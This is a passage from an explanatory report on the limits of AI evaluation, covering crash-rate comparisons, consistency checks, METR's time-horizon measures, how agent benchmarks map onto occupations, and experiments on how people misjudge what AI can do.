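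Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

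These comparisons use ordinary drivers, including tired and drunk ones. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than typical human drivers, but they don't establish that the cars are safer than the best drivers, which "superhuman" strictly requires. Crash counts may also fail to show how good the cars are. Manheim notes that self-driving cars have to keep to the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds. The crash rate also can't fall below zero, so two extremely safe systems would be hard to tell apart.

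Some outcomes can never be observed. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can verify if the suspect is in jail. Other outcomes are slow or expensive to measure, as when a laboratory has to make a protein to find out whether it works.

### Answers a machine can check

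A computer can check a formal proof, or run a program to see whether it works, even if no person could have produced either. Manheim thought people would probably recognise superhuman mathematics when AI could rigorously prove things that humans couldn't. AI's solutions to major open problems in 2026 have confirmed this.

Some machine-checked tests can also record performance well above the human level, because they measure a quantity instead of counting right answers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Each person was randomly assigned one of two AI models to help. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The score was the program's running time, so an improvement would count even if METR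 had not anticipated it. However, the pilot measured people working with AI, not AI working alone.

Much other work can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Easily checked tests can therefore make AI as a whole look more capable than it is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two models that led its overall index of benchmark results.

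### Finding mistakes without knowing the answer

Evaluators can sometimes show that two of a model's answers can't both be right, even when nobody knows the correct answers. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, because the team can't win without surviving the group stage. Fluri and colleagues call these tests consistency checks. Each one uses a rule that if certain inputs are related in one way, the true answers must be related in another.

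The method was tested on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. When a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. Among 200,000 such positions, these changes moved Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves before each rating reduced the failures only about three- to sixfold. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more than random sampling.

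Even a beginner could recognise the worst of these errors, although Leela would beat any grandmaster. An observer who judged the engine by its strangest mistakes would badly underrate it. Consistency checks are good at finding flaws, but they can't measure how far a system is ahead of people. Fluri and colleagues found that when engines have different designs, the more consistent one isn't necessarily the stronger player.

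Passing the checks doesn't prove much either. The researchers also tested whether a language model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, whether rewording a question changes the forecast, and whether forecasts satisfy Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). A forecaster who answered "50%" to everything would pass all three while knowing nothing about the future. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, had serious violations in 10.9%, 12.5% and 58.8% of cases, respectively. When the researchers told it to consider the opposite question before answering, serious violations of the first check fell to 2.9% but those caused by rewording rose to 17.3%, so fixing one inconsistency didn't make the model more consistent in general.

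Marro and colleagues have AI models look for each other's mistakes. One model writes a mathematics question and answers it. All the other models try to find a flaw, and the organisers drop the question if any objection holds up. Another model then answers the same question, and the model that wrote the question can either accept the answer or point to a specific error. A panel of AI judges decides whether the error is real, and people step in only if the judges disagree. Those people only have to decide whether, say, one counterexample refutes one step, so they don't have to understand a whole 50-page proof.

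A formula much like Elo's converts the results into a rating for each model, treating each question as an opponent. The chance that a model answers successfully is 1/(1 + e^−(β − θ)), where β is the model's strength and θ is the question's difficulty. In a trial with eight models, the ratings were stable and correlated well with conventional benchmarks.

Under this method, an answer counts as correct if no critic can show otherwise, so a mistake that every critic overlooks will pass. Questions can't be much harder than the best model can manage, because whoever writes a question must also give an answer that survives criticism. Critics can also object that an answer is too obscure to verify in the time allowed. This is sensible protection against bluffing, but it means a correct answer nobody can follow counts as a loss. The method can measure a model's ability to do work beyond what people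 could produce themselves, as long as the model can explain that work in steps a judge can check.

### Difficulty calculated in advance

Questions can often be much easier to write than to solve. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses sequences produced by a hidden rule. For instance, a model has to continue the list "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Someone who writes the question from the rule knows the answer, even though it may be hard for others to find.

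The test calculates a question's difficulty in bits before anyone has tried to solve it. A fixed language model assigns a probability to the rule's wording, given the visible part of the sequence, and less probable rules add more bits. The difficulty also increases with the number of words or word fragments the model writes to apply the rule. A rule with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits, and writing 256 fragments to apply it adds 8 more, for a difficulty of 18. Each extra bit doubles the effort a systematic search would take. The test rejects ambiguous sequences such as "a, b, b, c, c", which could continue with c if each letter appears as many times as its place in the alphabet, or with d if every letter after a appears twice.

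Across twelve language models, performance fell as calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The method can produce verified questions up to about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest model tested, so the scale should have room for future systems. But if no model can solve those questions yet, nobody can confirm that the calculations rank their difficulty correctly. The calculated difficulties are upper limits, because someone might find a simpler rule that gives the same sequence. The test measures skill at finding patterns, which may be a poor guide to how well a system would run a warehouse or treat a patient.

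### METR's tests in late 2026

METR has run into several of these problems at once. It published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the original version, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. In the update, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

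METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take humans, but for long tasks METR more often has to estimate that time instead of measuring it, as Cotra noted in March. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time is much more secure, because it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR had also ignored failed human attempts when estimating task lengths, and including them raised the horizons by 28–47%.

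The time a task takes people doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

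People also become less reliable on longer tasks, so it matters that METR's usual measure uses a fixed 50% success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's usual measure over the same period. If a model became more reliable than the testers at every length, this horizon could no longer be measured, because there would be no length at which the model's reliability fell to theirs.

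Tasks that need judgement are harder to score because METR has to rely on people's opinions. In one such task, AI models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers marked the results. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, although ratings had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The researchers can still see what is wrong with the models' designs, as grandmasters could with Mac Hack VI's moves. If models became much better than the researchers at designing tests, the researchers' marks would become a poor guide.

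## Which kinds of work AI benchmarks cover

METR tests AI mainly on software and AI research, so its results are little help in judging how well AI handles invoices, contracts or warehouse stock. Most tests of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using websites, software or other tools, also lean towards programming. Office administration gets plenty of tests, while management, law and physical work get few, so test makers are not simply avoiding dull work.

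### Matching tests to jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the jobs that Americans do. The list of jobs comes from O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations in 23 job families, as well as 41 general work activities, such as getting information or operating vehicles.

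The language model GPT-5 labeled each task with every job family and activity it involved. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from the larger benchmarks five at a time and stopped once new batches added almost no new categories, which left 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop hold two-thirds of all the tasks but supplied only 14% of the sample, so the results describe the variety of tests better than the number of tasks. This sampling method seems like the right choice, since WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks are much alike.

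People then checked some of GPT-5's matches. The paper's main text describes two annotators, 90 tasks and agreement of about 90%, but its appendix describes three graduate students, 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% for jobs and 93% for activities. The students judged matches that GPT-5 had already made, and it's easier to accept a plausible answer than to reach it independently. Errors in one match out of ten couldn't create the largest gaps in the results, but they could distort the smallest categories. Legal work has only about 58 matches, so a few dozen mistakes would change its share a lot.

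### Plenty of programming, and a fair amount of office work

The sample produced 19,179 matches with job families because most tasks fitted more than one family. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the audit, gives the counts for the three families at the top of this table, and Wang and colleagues give percentages for the others. The employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*.

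| Job family | Share of test matches | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45% | 3.4% |
| Office and administrative support | 17% | 11.8% |
| Management | 3.5% (1.4% in the paper's text) | 7.1% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Computing's share of benchmark coverage is about 13 times its share of employment. The paper makes the imbalance look smaller by putting computing at 7.6% of employment, and it doesn't show how it reached that figure. Its chart shows 5.2 million computing workers and 18.2 million in office support, which is consistent with computing's official 3.4% share of employment. The share was still 3.4% a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026).

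The figures for management are also inconsistent. The text gives 1.4% of matches, but the chart shows 676 matches, or 3.5%. By either figure, management's share of matches is no more than half its share of employment.

Office and administrative support gets more than its share of benchmark coverage. This job family includes data entry and routine clerical work, so it is about the closest official category to tedious work. According to the selection argument about Moravec's paradox, researchers should neglect such work. They may well neglect particular kinds, such as stock replenishment, but not the family as a whole.

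Business and financial operations, which employ 6.7% of workers, also have some demanding tests. Wang and colleagues broke agents' work into steps and found that few tasks needed more than six steps, except in computing, business and office work.

Benchmarks cover little physical work, although transportation and material moving employs 8.9% of American workers, including 2.8 million people who stock shelves and fill orders. Only two of the 43 benchmarks test physical work, and they supplied 350 of the 10,288 sampled tasks. One of them, Fujitsu's *FieldWorkArena* (2025), uses data from factories, warehouses and shops. Wang and colleagues looked for more robotics benchmarks, but many tested only simple movements such as grasping, or showed the robot a picture of the goal instead of describing a job in words, so they advise caution about their results for physical work. Much physical work is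 tedious, but the difficulty of turning it into a test explains the shortage of benchmarks at least as well as boredom does.

Benchmarks also cover the 41 work activities very unevenly. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* lists 6,840 test tasks for working with computers and none for guiding subordinates or developing teams. Wang and colleagues divided employment among all 41 activities according to how much each one matters in each job, so the average activity gets 2.4%. They emphasise that the two most tested activities, getting information and working with computers, make up only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, but neither share is below average. Since most of these agents operate software, it is also unsurprising that their tests involve computers.

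### Ten times as many benchmarks, but less coverage

In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), Blair Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia matched 452 benchmarks to the same 41 activities to help banks choose language models using public results. The benchmarks covered only 24 of the activities. Wang and colleagues found that less than a tenth as many benchmarks covered 85.4% of them, or 35 activities.

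Part of the explanation is that the two collections contain different kinds of test. Hudson used benchmarks with published scores for language models, which mostly test knowledge, reasoning and coding. Wang and colleagues deliberately included benchmarks of physical work and simulations in which agents deal with other people, and even a few of these can cover activities that hundreds of exams do not.

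The matching rules also differ. Hudson matched each benchmark to the activities it mainly measures, whereas GPT-5 labelled each task with every activity it involves. Under GPT-5's rule, a single office task that includes some negotiation counts as covering negotiation. So 35 is closer to the number of activities that appear somewhere in the tests, and 24 to the number that benchmark designers set out to test. Hudson describes the matches as provisional.

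Hudson's collection of 452 benchmarks has none for 17 activities, including operating vehicles, staffing, coaching and resolving conflicts. More than 300 of the benchmarks involve processing information, and more than 300 involve making decisions and solving problems.

A benchmark can also exist but get little attention. Hudson ranks models by weighting each benchmark by discrimination × coverage × recency, each between 0 and 1. Discrimination measures how far apart the top ten recent models score, coverage is the share of recent models with a published score, and recency is higher if the newest models have been tested on it. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054, even though it separates the best models very well. Hudson acknowledges that this penalises specialist tests, such as those for regulatory compliance. A model could do superbly on one of these tests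 and hardly move up the ranking.

### How test makers choose tasks

The ARC-AGI series uses puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. The solver sees a few small grids of coloured squares, each paired with a transformed version, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. After o3 succeeded on the first version, the organisers released a second with harder puzzles, keeping only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

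Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, consists of expert-level questions from many academic fields. It includes only questions that every model tested beforehand had failed to answer, so scores had to start low. Both the exam and the second version of ARC-AGI still showed differences between the leading models in mid-2026, so Hudson's method gives them more weight than older tests.

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers work chosen for its economic value. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and experts based them on work they had produced. Graders compare the AI's output with an expert's. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, equalled or beat the expert in 83.0% of comparisons, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

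GPT-5.4's score of 83.0% on GDPval doesn't make it superhuman in the strict sense, because the benchmark compares its work with one professional's on each task. Ties also count as successes, so a system that always matched the expert would score 100%. GDPval covers a wide range of work for its size. The 220 GDPval tasks in the audit covered 11 of the 23 job families, while all 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, covered three.

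Each benchmark's rule for choosing tasks leaves out some kinds of work. ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam are meant to show where AI still falls short, so there is no reason for them to include work that AI already does well. GDPval can include such work, but only if it belongs to an occupation with large economic value and produces something a professional can judge.

### Tests of tedious work

At least one benchmark covers tedious work on purpose. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 532 chores for agents to do on simulated websites, including an online shop and a discussion forum. One chore is to add up the comments on the forum's top 40 posts. Others are to collect review scores from a long page of products, or to remember pricing rules from one page while working on another.

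The researchers tried early ideas for chores on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, looked for its weaknesses, and revised the tasks to avoid making them too simple. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed at most 6.8% of the chores, compared with 42.8% of the tasks in WebArena, the older benchmark that uses the same websites. GPT-5 completed less than 50% of the chores. Those models are now old, but the results show that work that bores people isn't necessarily easy for a language model.

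Scores also depend on how an agent has to do the work. An ordinary program with access to the forum's database could add up 40 numbers instantly, but the agents had to move through the pages much as a person would and keep track of what they had read. Their low scores are therefore evidence only about web-browsing agents, and other software may do the same job much better.

WebArena's scoring also contained mistakes, which Miyai and colleagues tried to avoid. About 20% of its tasks had ambiguous instructions or faulty labels. One task was to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and failed, because the reference label was a statement that the site couldn't sort products by rating.

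*JobBench* covers work that people would like to hand over to AI. Li and colleagues used a survey in which more than 1,500 American workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over each of their duties. They selected 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 and large total wages, then built 130 tasks from duties that also scored above 3. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against reference material, and one of the resulting tasks is to compare several years of water-quality data with government guidance.

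A worker might want to hand over a duty because it is difficult, stressful or too time-consuming, not only because it is tedious. ACTION, an American research institute that supported the project, nonetheless promotes *JobBench* as a test of work that people find exhausting.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% on the harder half of *JobBench* in May 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%, less than half its GDPval figure, although the scoring systems are too different for a direct comparison. *JobBench* divides each task's requirements into chains, and an agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every requirement in it. *JobBench* excludes tasks where the agents' combined attempts met 90% or less of the requirements. This removes work that is far beyond current AI, but it doesn't favour work that is easy for AI.

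*WebChoreArena* covers tedious work and *JobBench* covers unwanted work, but neither specifically selects tasks that are both tedious for people and easy for machines. A conventional benchmark of such tasks would have little commercial or scientific appeal because the leading models would already achieve the maximum score.

Li and colleagues also looked at whether researchers and start-ups focus on occupations where AI already does well. They used a language model to match recent papers on AI agents, and start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, to the 35 occupations. They then compared the number of papers and start-ups for each occupation with the average score of Claude and GPT models. The correlation was −0.15 for papers and −0.34 for start-ups, so occupations where AI did worse tended to have more of both.

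This is one of the few direct measurements of the selection that Narayanan suspected, but it is weak evidence. With 35 occupations, a correlation of −0.15 could easily be chance, and −0.34 only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. The pattern could also reflect the good reason researchers and founders have to work on problems that AI hasn't solved. The comparison also leaves out most of the labour market, because it covers only occupations where workers wanted automation.

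### When a gap in testing hides an ability

Wang and colleagues blame the gaps on "methodological convenience". They argue that test makers prefer fields where it is easy to write clear instructions and check the answers. This is an interpretation, since the researchers didn't measure convenience, but it fits the results better than the idea that test makers avoid boring work. Matching invoices to payments is dull, but a computer can check the answer at once, whereas it may take years to find out whether a more interesting decision, such as a company's entry into a new market, was right.

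Test makers also need an environment for an agent to work in. They can copy a public software project, but a hospital can't give them its emergency department for testing. According to OpenTrain AI's summary of OccuBench, existing benchmarks cover only the few fields with public environments. OccuBench uses language models to simulate the missing environments across 65 specialised fields, from emergency triage to customs processing. This makes wider testing possible, though an agent that does well in a simulated hospital may have learned little about a real one.

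Management and law show that a field can lack tests without being tedious or unreadable. Using a language model's classification, Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Lawyers can read a contract that an AI has drafted, and many people care whether it is good, but it can be hard to grade because two competent lawyers may disagree about its quality.

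A lack of tests in a field doesn't show whether AI is strong or weak there. Few people had tested AI on the kind of reasoning that business-school case studies require. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, gave models 615 questions from these case studies, including one about whether a hospital should promote a brilliant but uncooperative doctor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the requirements and GPT-5.4 met 87.2%.

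But the same models met every requirement on fewer than half of the questions. On the management tasks in *JobBench*, GPT-5.4 scored only 23.5%, well below its average across all occupations. Those tasks require an agent to find and reconcile information in several documents, while a business-school case supplies the story and asks for an analysis. AI looks strong at management on the cases and weak on *JobBench*, but neither test measures outcomes, such as whether a company did better after following the advice, so neither can show that evaluators have missed a superhuman manager.

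An audit of public benchmarks also leaves out companies' private tests. Toloka, which supplies data and tests for AI, has one with 154 cases based on a logistics firm's internal operations, including shipment tracking and equipment maintenance. Such tests may give a firm a good idea of what AI can do in a field that looks almost untested from outside.

The audit's most important limit for tedious, fast and unreadable work is that its list of jobs, O\*NET, describes only what people do for a living. Wang and colleagues used O\*NET so that existing AI tests wouldn't influence their picture of work, which lets the audit identify human jobs that those tests neglect. But the audit has no category for work that no human could do, such as reacting to thousands of price changes within a millisecond. It also covers only agent benchmarks, so a specialised program that restocks shops or designs proteins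 could be far better than any person without appearing in the results.

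## Experiments on how people judge what AI can do

Many jobs have no public benchmark, so people often have to guess how well an AI system would do them from what they have seen it do elsewhere. Several experiments have studied these guesses, and a recurring finding is that people assume the tasks that are hard or easy for them are also hard or easy for AI. This assumption, called human projection, leads people to underrate AI at some tasks and overrate it at others. It concerns people's forecasts of how a machine will perform, whereas anthropocentric bias concerns the standards by which they judge it.

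### What one mistake seems to reveal

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) gives the most detailed account. In its model, people assume that skill in a subject is a single quantity, ability, and that every problem has a level of difficulty. They expect abler people to succeed more often, and everyone to succeed less often on harder problems. They therefore treat success on a hard problem as strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one as strong evidence of low ability. School tests commonly use the same kind of model to estimate pupils' ability.

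Suppose a strong pupil gets 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 10%. A teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak, and sees one of the pupil's answers.

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Easy problem, wrong | 5% |
| Hard problem, wrong | 31% |
| Easy problem, right | 55% |
| Hard problem, right | 86% |

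This reasoning works for pupils because the same problems tend to be hard for all of them. People who project apply it to AI too, and judge how hard a problem is for AI by how hard it is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux model the difficulty a person perceives for AI as λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for AI). λ measures how much the person projects, from 0 if they judge the difficulty for AI correctly to 1 if they judge it entirely by the difficulty for humans.

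Suppose an AI fails one problem in five, regardless of how hard people find the problem. A mistake in simple subtraction is then no more informative about its ability than a mistake in calculus. But a person who projects human difficulty onto the AI will take the subtraction mistake as a sign that it is bad at mathematics in general, and will expect it to do worst on calculus.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers in mathematics

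Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They gave the problems to adults online and defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

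Then 911 other participants predicted how ChatGPT would do, and 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. They tried each problem themselves before estimating the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered it correctly, and they could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. For each additional percentage point of difficulty, the predicted chance of success fell by 0.65 points for a person and by 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, but it actually got about 80% of both right.

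Participants' average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to the truth, but they were too optimistic about easy problems and too pessimistic about hard ones. Their predictions explained 39% of the variation in how people did on different problems, but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that people project only partly, or that they considered ChatGPT better at mathematics. Among those predicting a human's performance, the most optimistic tenth had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

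Dreyfuss and Raux also showed participants one of the solver's answers to see how it changed their prediction for another, difficult problem. Success on a hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT more than success on an easy one. The rise was an estimated 0.16 points larger for each point of difficulty, or about 13 points larger for a problem that 87% of people fail than for one that 7% fail. Failure on an easy problem lowered expectations more than failure on a hard one, but this effect was about half as strong. Raux later said in an interview, MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

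The version of ChatGPT in the experiment dates from August 2023 and is long obsolete. This matters less than it would in a test of AI, because the finding concerns people's beliefs. But those beliefs may also be out of date, because only 24% of those who judged ChatGPT had ever interacted with AI, and far more people use it now.

Projection isn't always a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same problems to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and its success rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each point of human difficulty. People had expected a similar drop, 0.32 points, from ChatGPT. Applied to Bard, the same beliefs would have been roughly right about the effect of difficulty but too optimistic about the overall success rate. Several of the studies prompted by Moravec's paradox also found that, within a single kind of work, tasks that people find harder are usually harder for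 AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error. They argue that a user who knows little about a system may sensibly start from what people find difficult, because learning about every task separately would take much longer.

### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Mistaken beliefs might not last if people kept seeing how well AI did, so Dreyfuss and Raux worked out what a firm would do if it fully projected human difficulty onto AI but learned from experience. The firm has one task that is easy for people and one that is hard for them, and it can give either task to people or to AI.

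Such a firm never settles on using AI for just one of the tasks. If AI does better than people at that task, the firm concludes that AI is more capable than it thought and gives it the other task too. If AI does worse, the firm stops using it altogether. But the firm can go on using no AI indefinitely, even if AI is far better than people at one of the tasks, because it sees no results that could correct its low opinion. If AI gradually improves, the firm adopts it too late and then uses it for too much. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a related argument that the benefit people get from an uneven AI depends on both its average quality and whether they can find the tasks it does reliably.

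In the accompanying experiment, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw whether each answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. The AI solved 66% of each, so the best strategy was to assign the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants then made a final choice for ten new problems of each type.

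Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw a "black box", which the instructions described without humanlike terms. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. A smaller share of the Morgan group chose the best policy (55%, compared with 73%).

These figures come from just 117 people. An earlier round with 309 people also found that the black-box description reduced overuse of AI, but the description didn't lead more people to the best policy, so the finding about overuse is more secure than the finding about good choices. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants in that round had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second round. The black-box description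 also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in overuse remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

We can learn little from the experiment about how often projection leads people to reject a useful AI, because the researchers chose success rates that would encourage overuse. On the 20 final problems, the best policy would give about 14.4 correct answers on average, using AI for everything 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1. Overlooking the AI's strength and using only people would therefore lose more than three times as many correct answers as using only AI.

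### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux then applied the idea to Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. Asked which car seat to buy, for instance, it might explain where in the car to put the seat, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

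The researchers found pairs of real mistakes that parents rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. The 905 participants, who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one, each saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw mistakes a person might make, and the other half saw stranger ones. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the stranger mistakes. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles, and 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones.

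Over the next three weeks, only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) asked the chatbot a question. The difference is in the same direction as the other results, but the numbers are too small to estimate the effect on use reliably. Parents rated most of Dewey's answers highly useful, so the people put off by a strange mistake were turning away from a generally good service.

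A more recent experiment found no clear sign that people would pay less for an AI tool after mistakes on easy tasks than after mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. The average was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

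On a questionnaire, people's opinion of AI did fall more after errors on easy diagrams than on hard ones. So the difficulty of the failed task may affect what people say about AI more than what they do with it. However, the diagrams ranged only from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a branch, a much narrower range of difficulty than fourth-grade to high-school mathematics. The study was also designed to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

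### How far people generalise from an answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to judge whether it will get another right. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, physics and moral judgement. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

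For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, doesn't change how well they expect the model to do arithmetic. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A program trained on the survey predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. If a model gets a basic question about colour right, people are unlikely to change their view of how it will do on advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer is more likely to make them doubt the model's ability.

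Vafa and colleagues also found that people were overconfident in the models, especially the larger ones, even though greater sensitivity to failure might be expected to cause underestimates. They describe a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it succeed may trust it with all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than from a weaker model that is obviously good only at arithmetic.

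The researchers used the program trained on the survey to estimate people's likely expectations, then compared these with the performance of eight models. Expectations fitted GPT-4 best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when the user needed to be 99% sure of a correct answer. The gap was small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best of the eight), so the result shows that a stronger model can be harder to judge, but not that it usually is.

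People also expect AI to be more evenly capable than it is. In January 2023, 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics for *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). After every 12 questions, they estimated their own score and that of another person or an AI. Those who received no feedback expected the other person to score 0.8 points more than they had, and the AI to score 3.0 points more.

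Feedback only partly corrected this. Kelly and colleagues had matched the AI systems to people of similar accuracy, but after seeing 15 sets of results, participants still rated the more accurate systems about 0.6 points higher than the matching people, and the less accurate systems about 0.2 points higher.

Participants assumed much more strongly about AI than about people that being good at one topic meant being good at the others. After seeing a weak AI's first results, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating it. People can therefore overestimate an AI in general and still miss what it does best. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such intuitions go wrong because AI lacks some of the mental processes behind human performance, so its success at one task does not reliably predict success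 at another.

Projection also affects predictions about AI's choices. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked people to make decisions about matters such as risk, waiting for money and sharing it, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

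These decisions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether people overrate or underrate AI's ability. But its results make it less likely that projection is limited to mathematics or will disappear as people get used to AI. When participants in He and colleagues' experiment were asked to predict other people's choices instead, they relied on their own choices to a similar extent but predicted much more accurately.

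### Too much faith in AI at simple tasks

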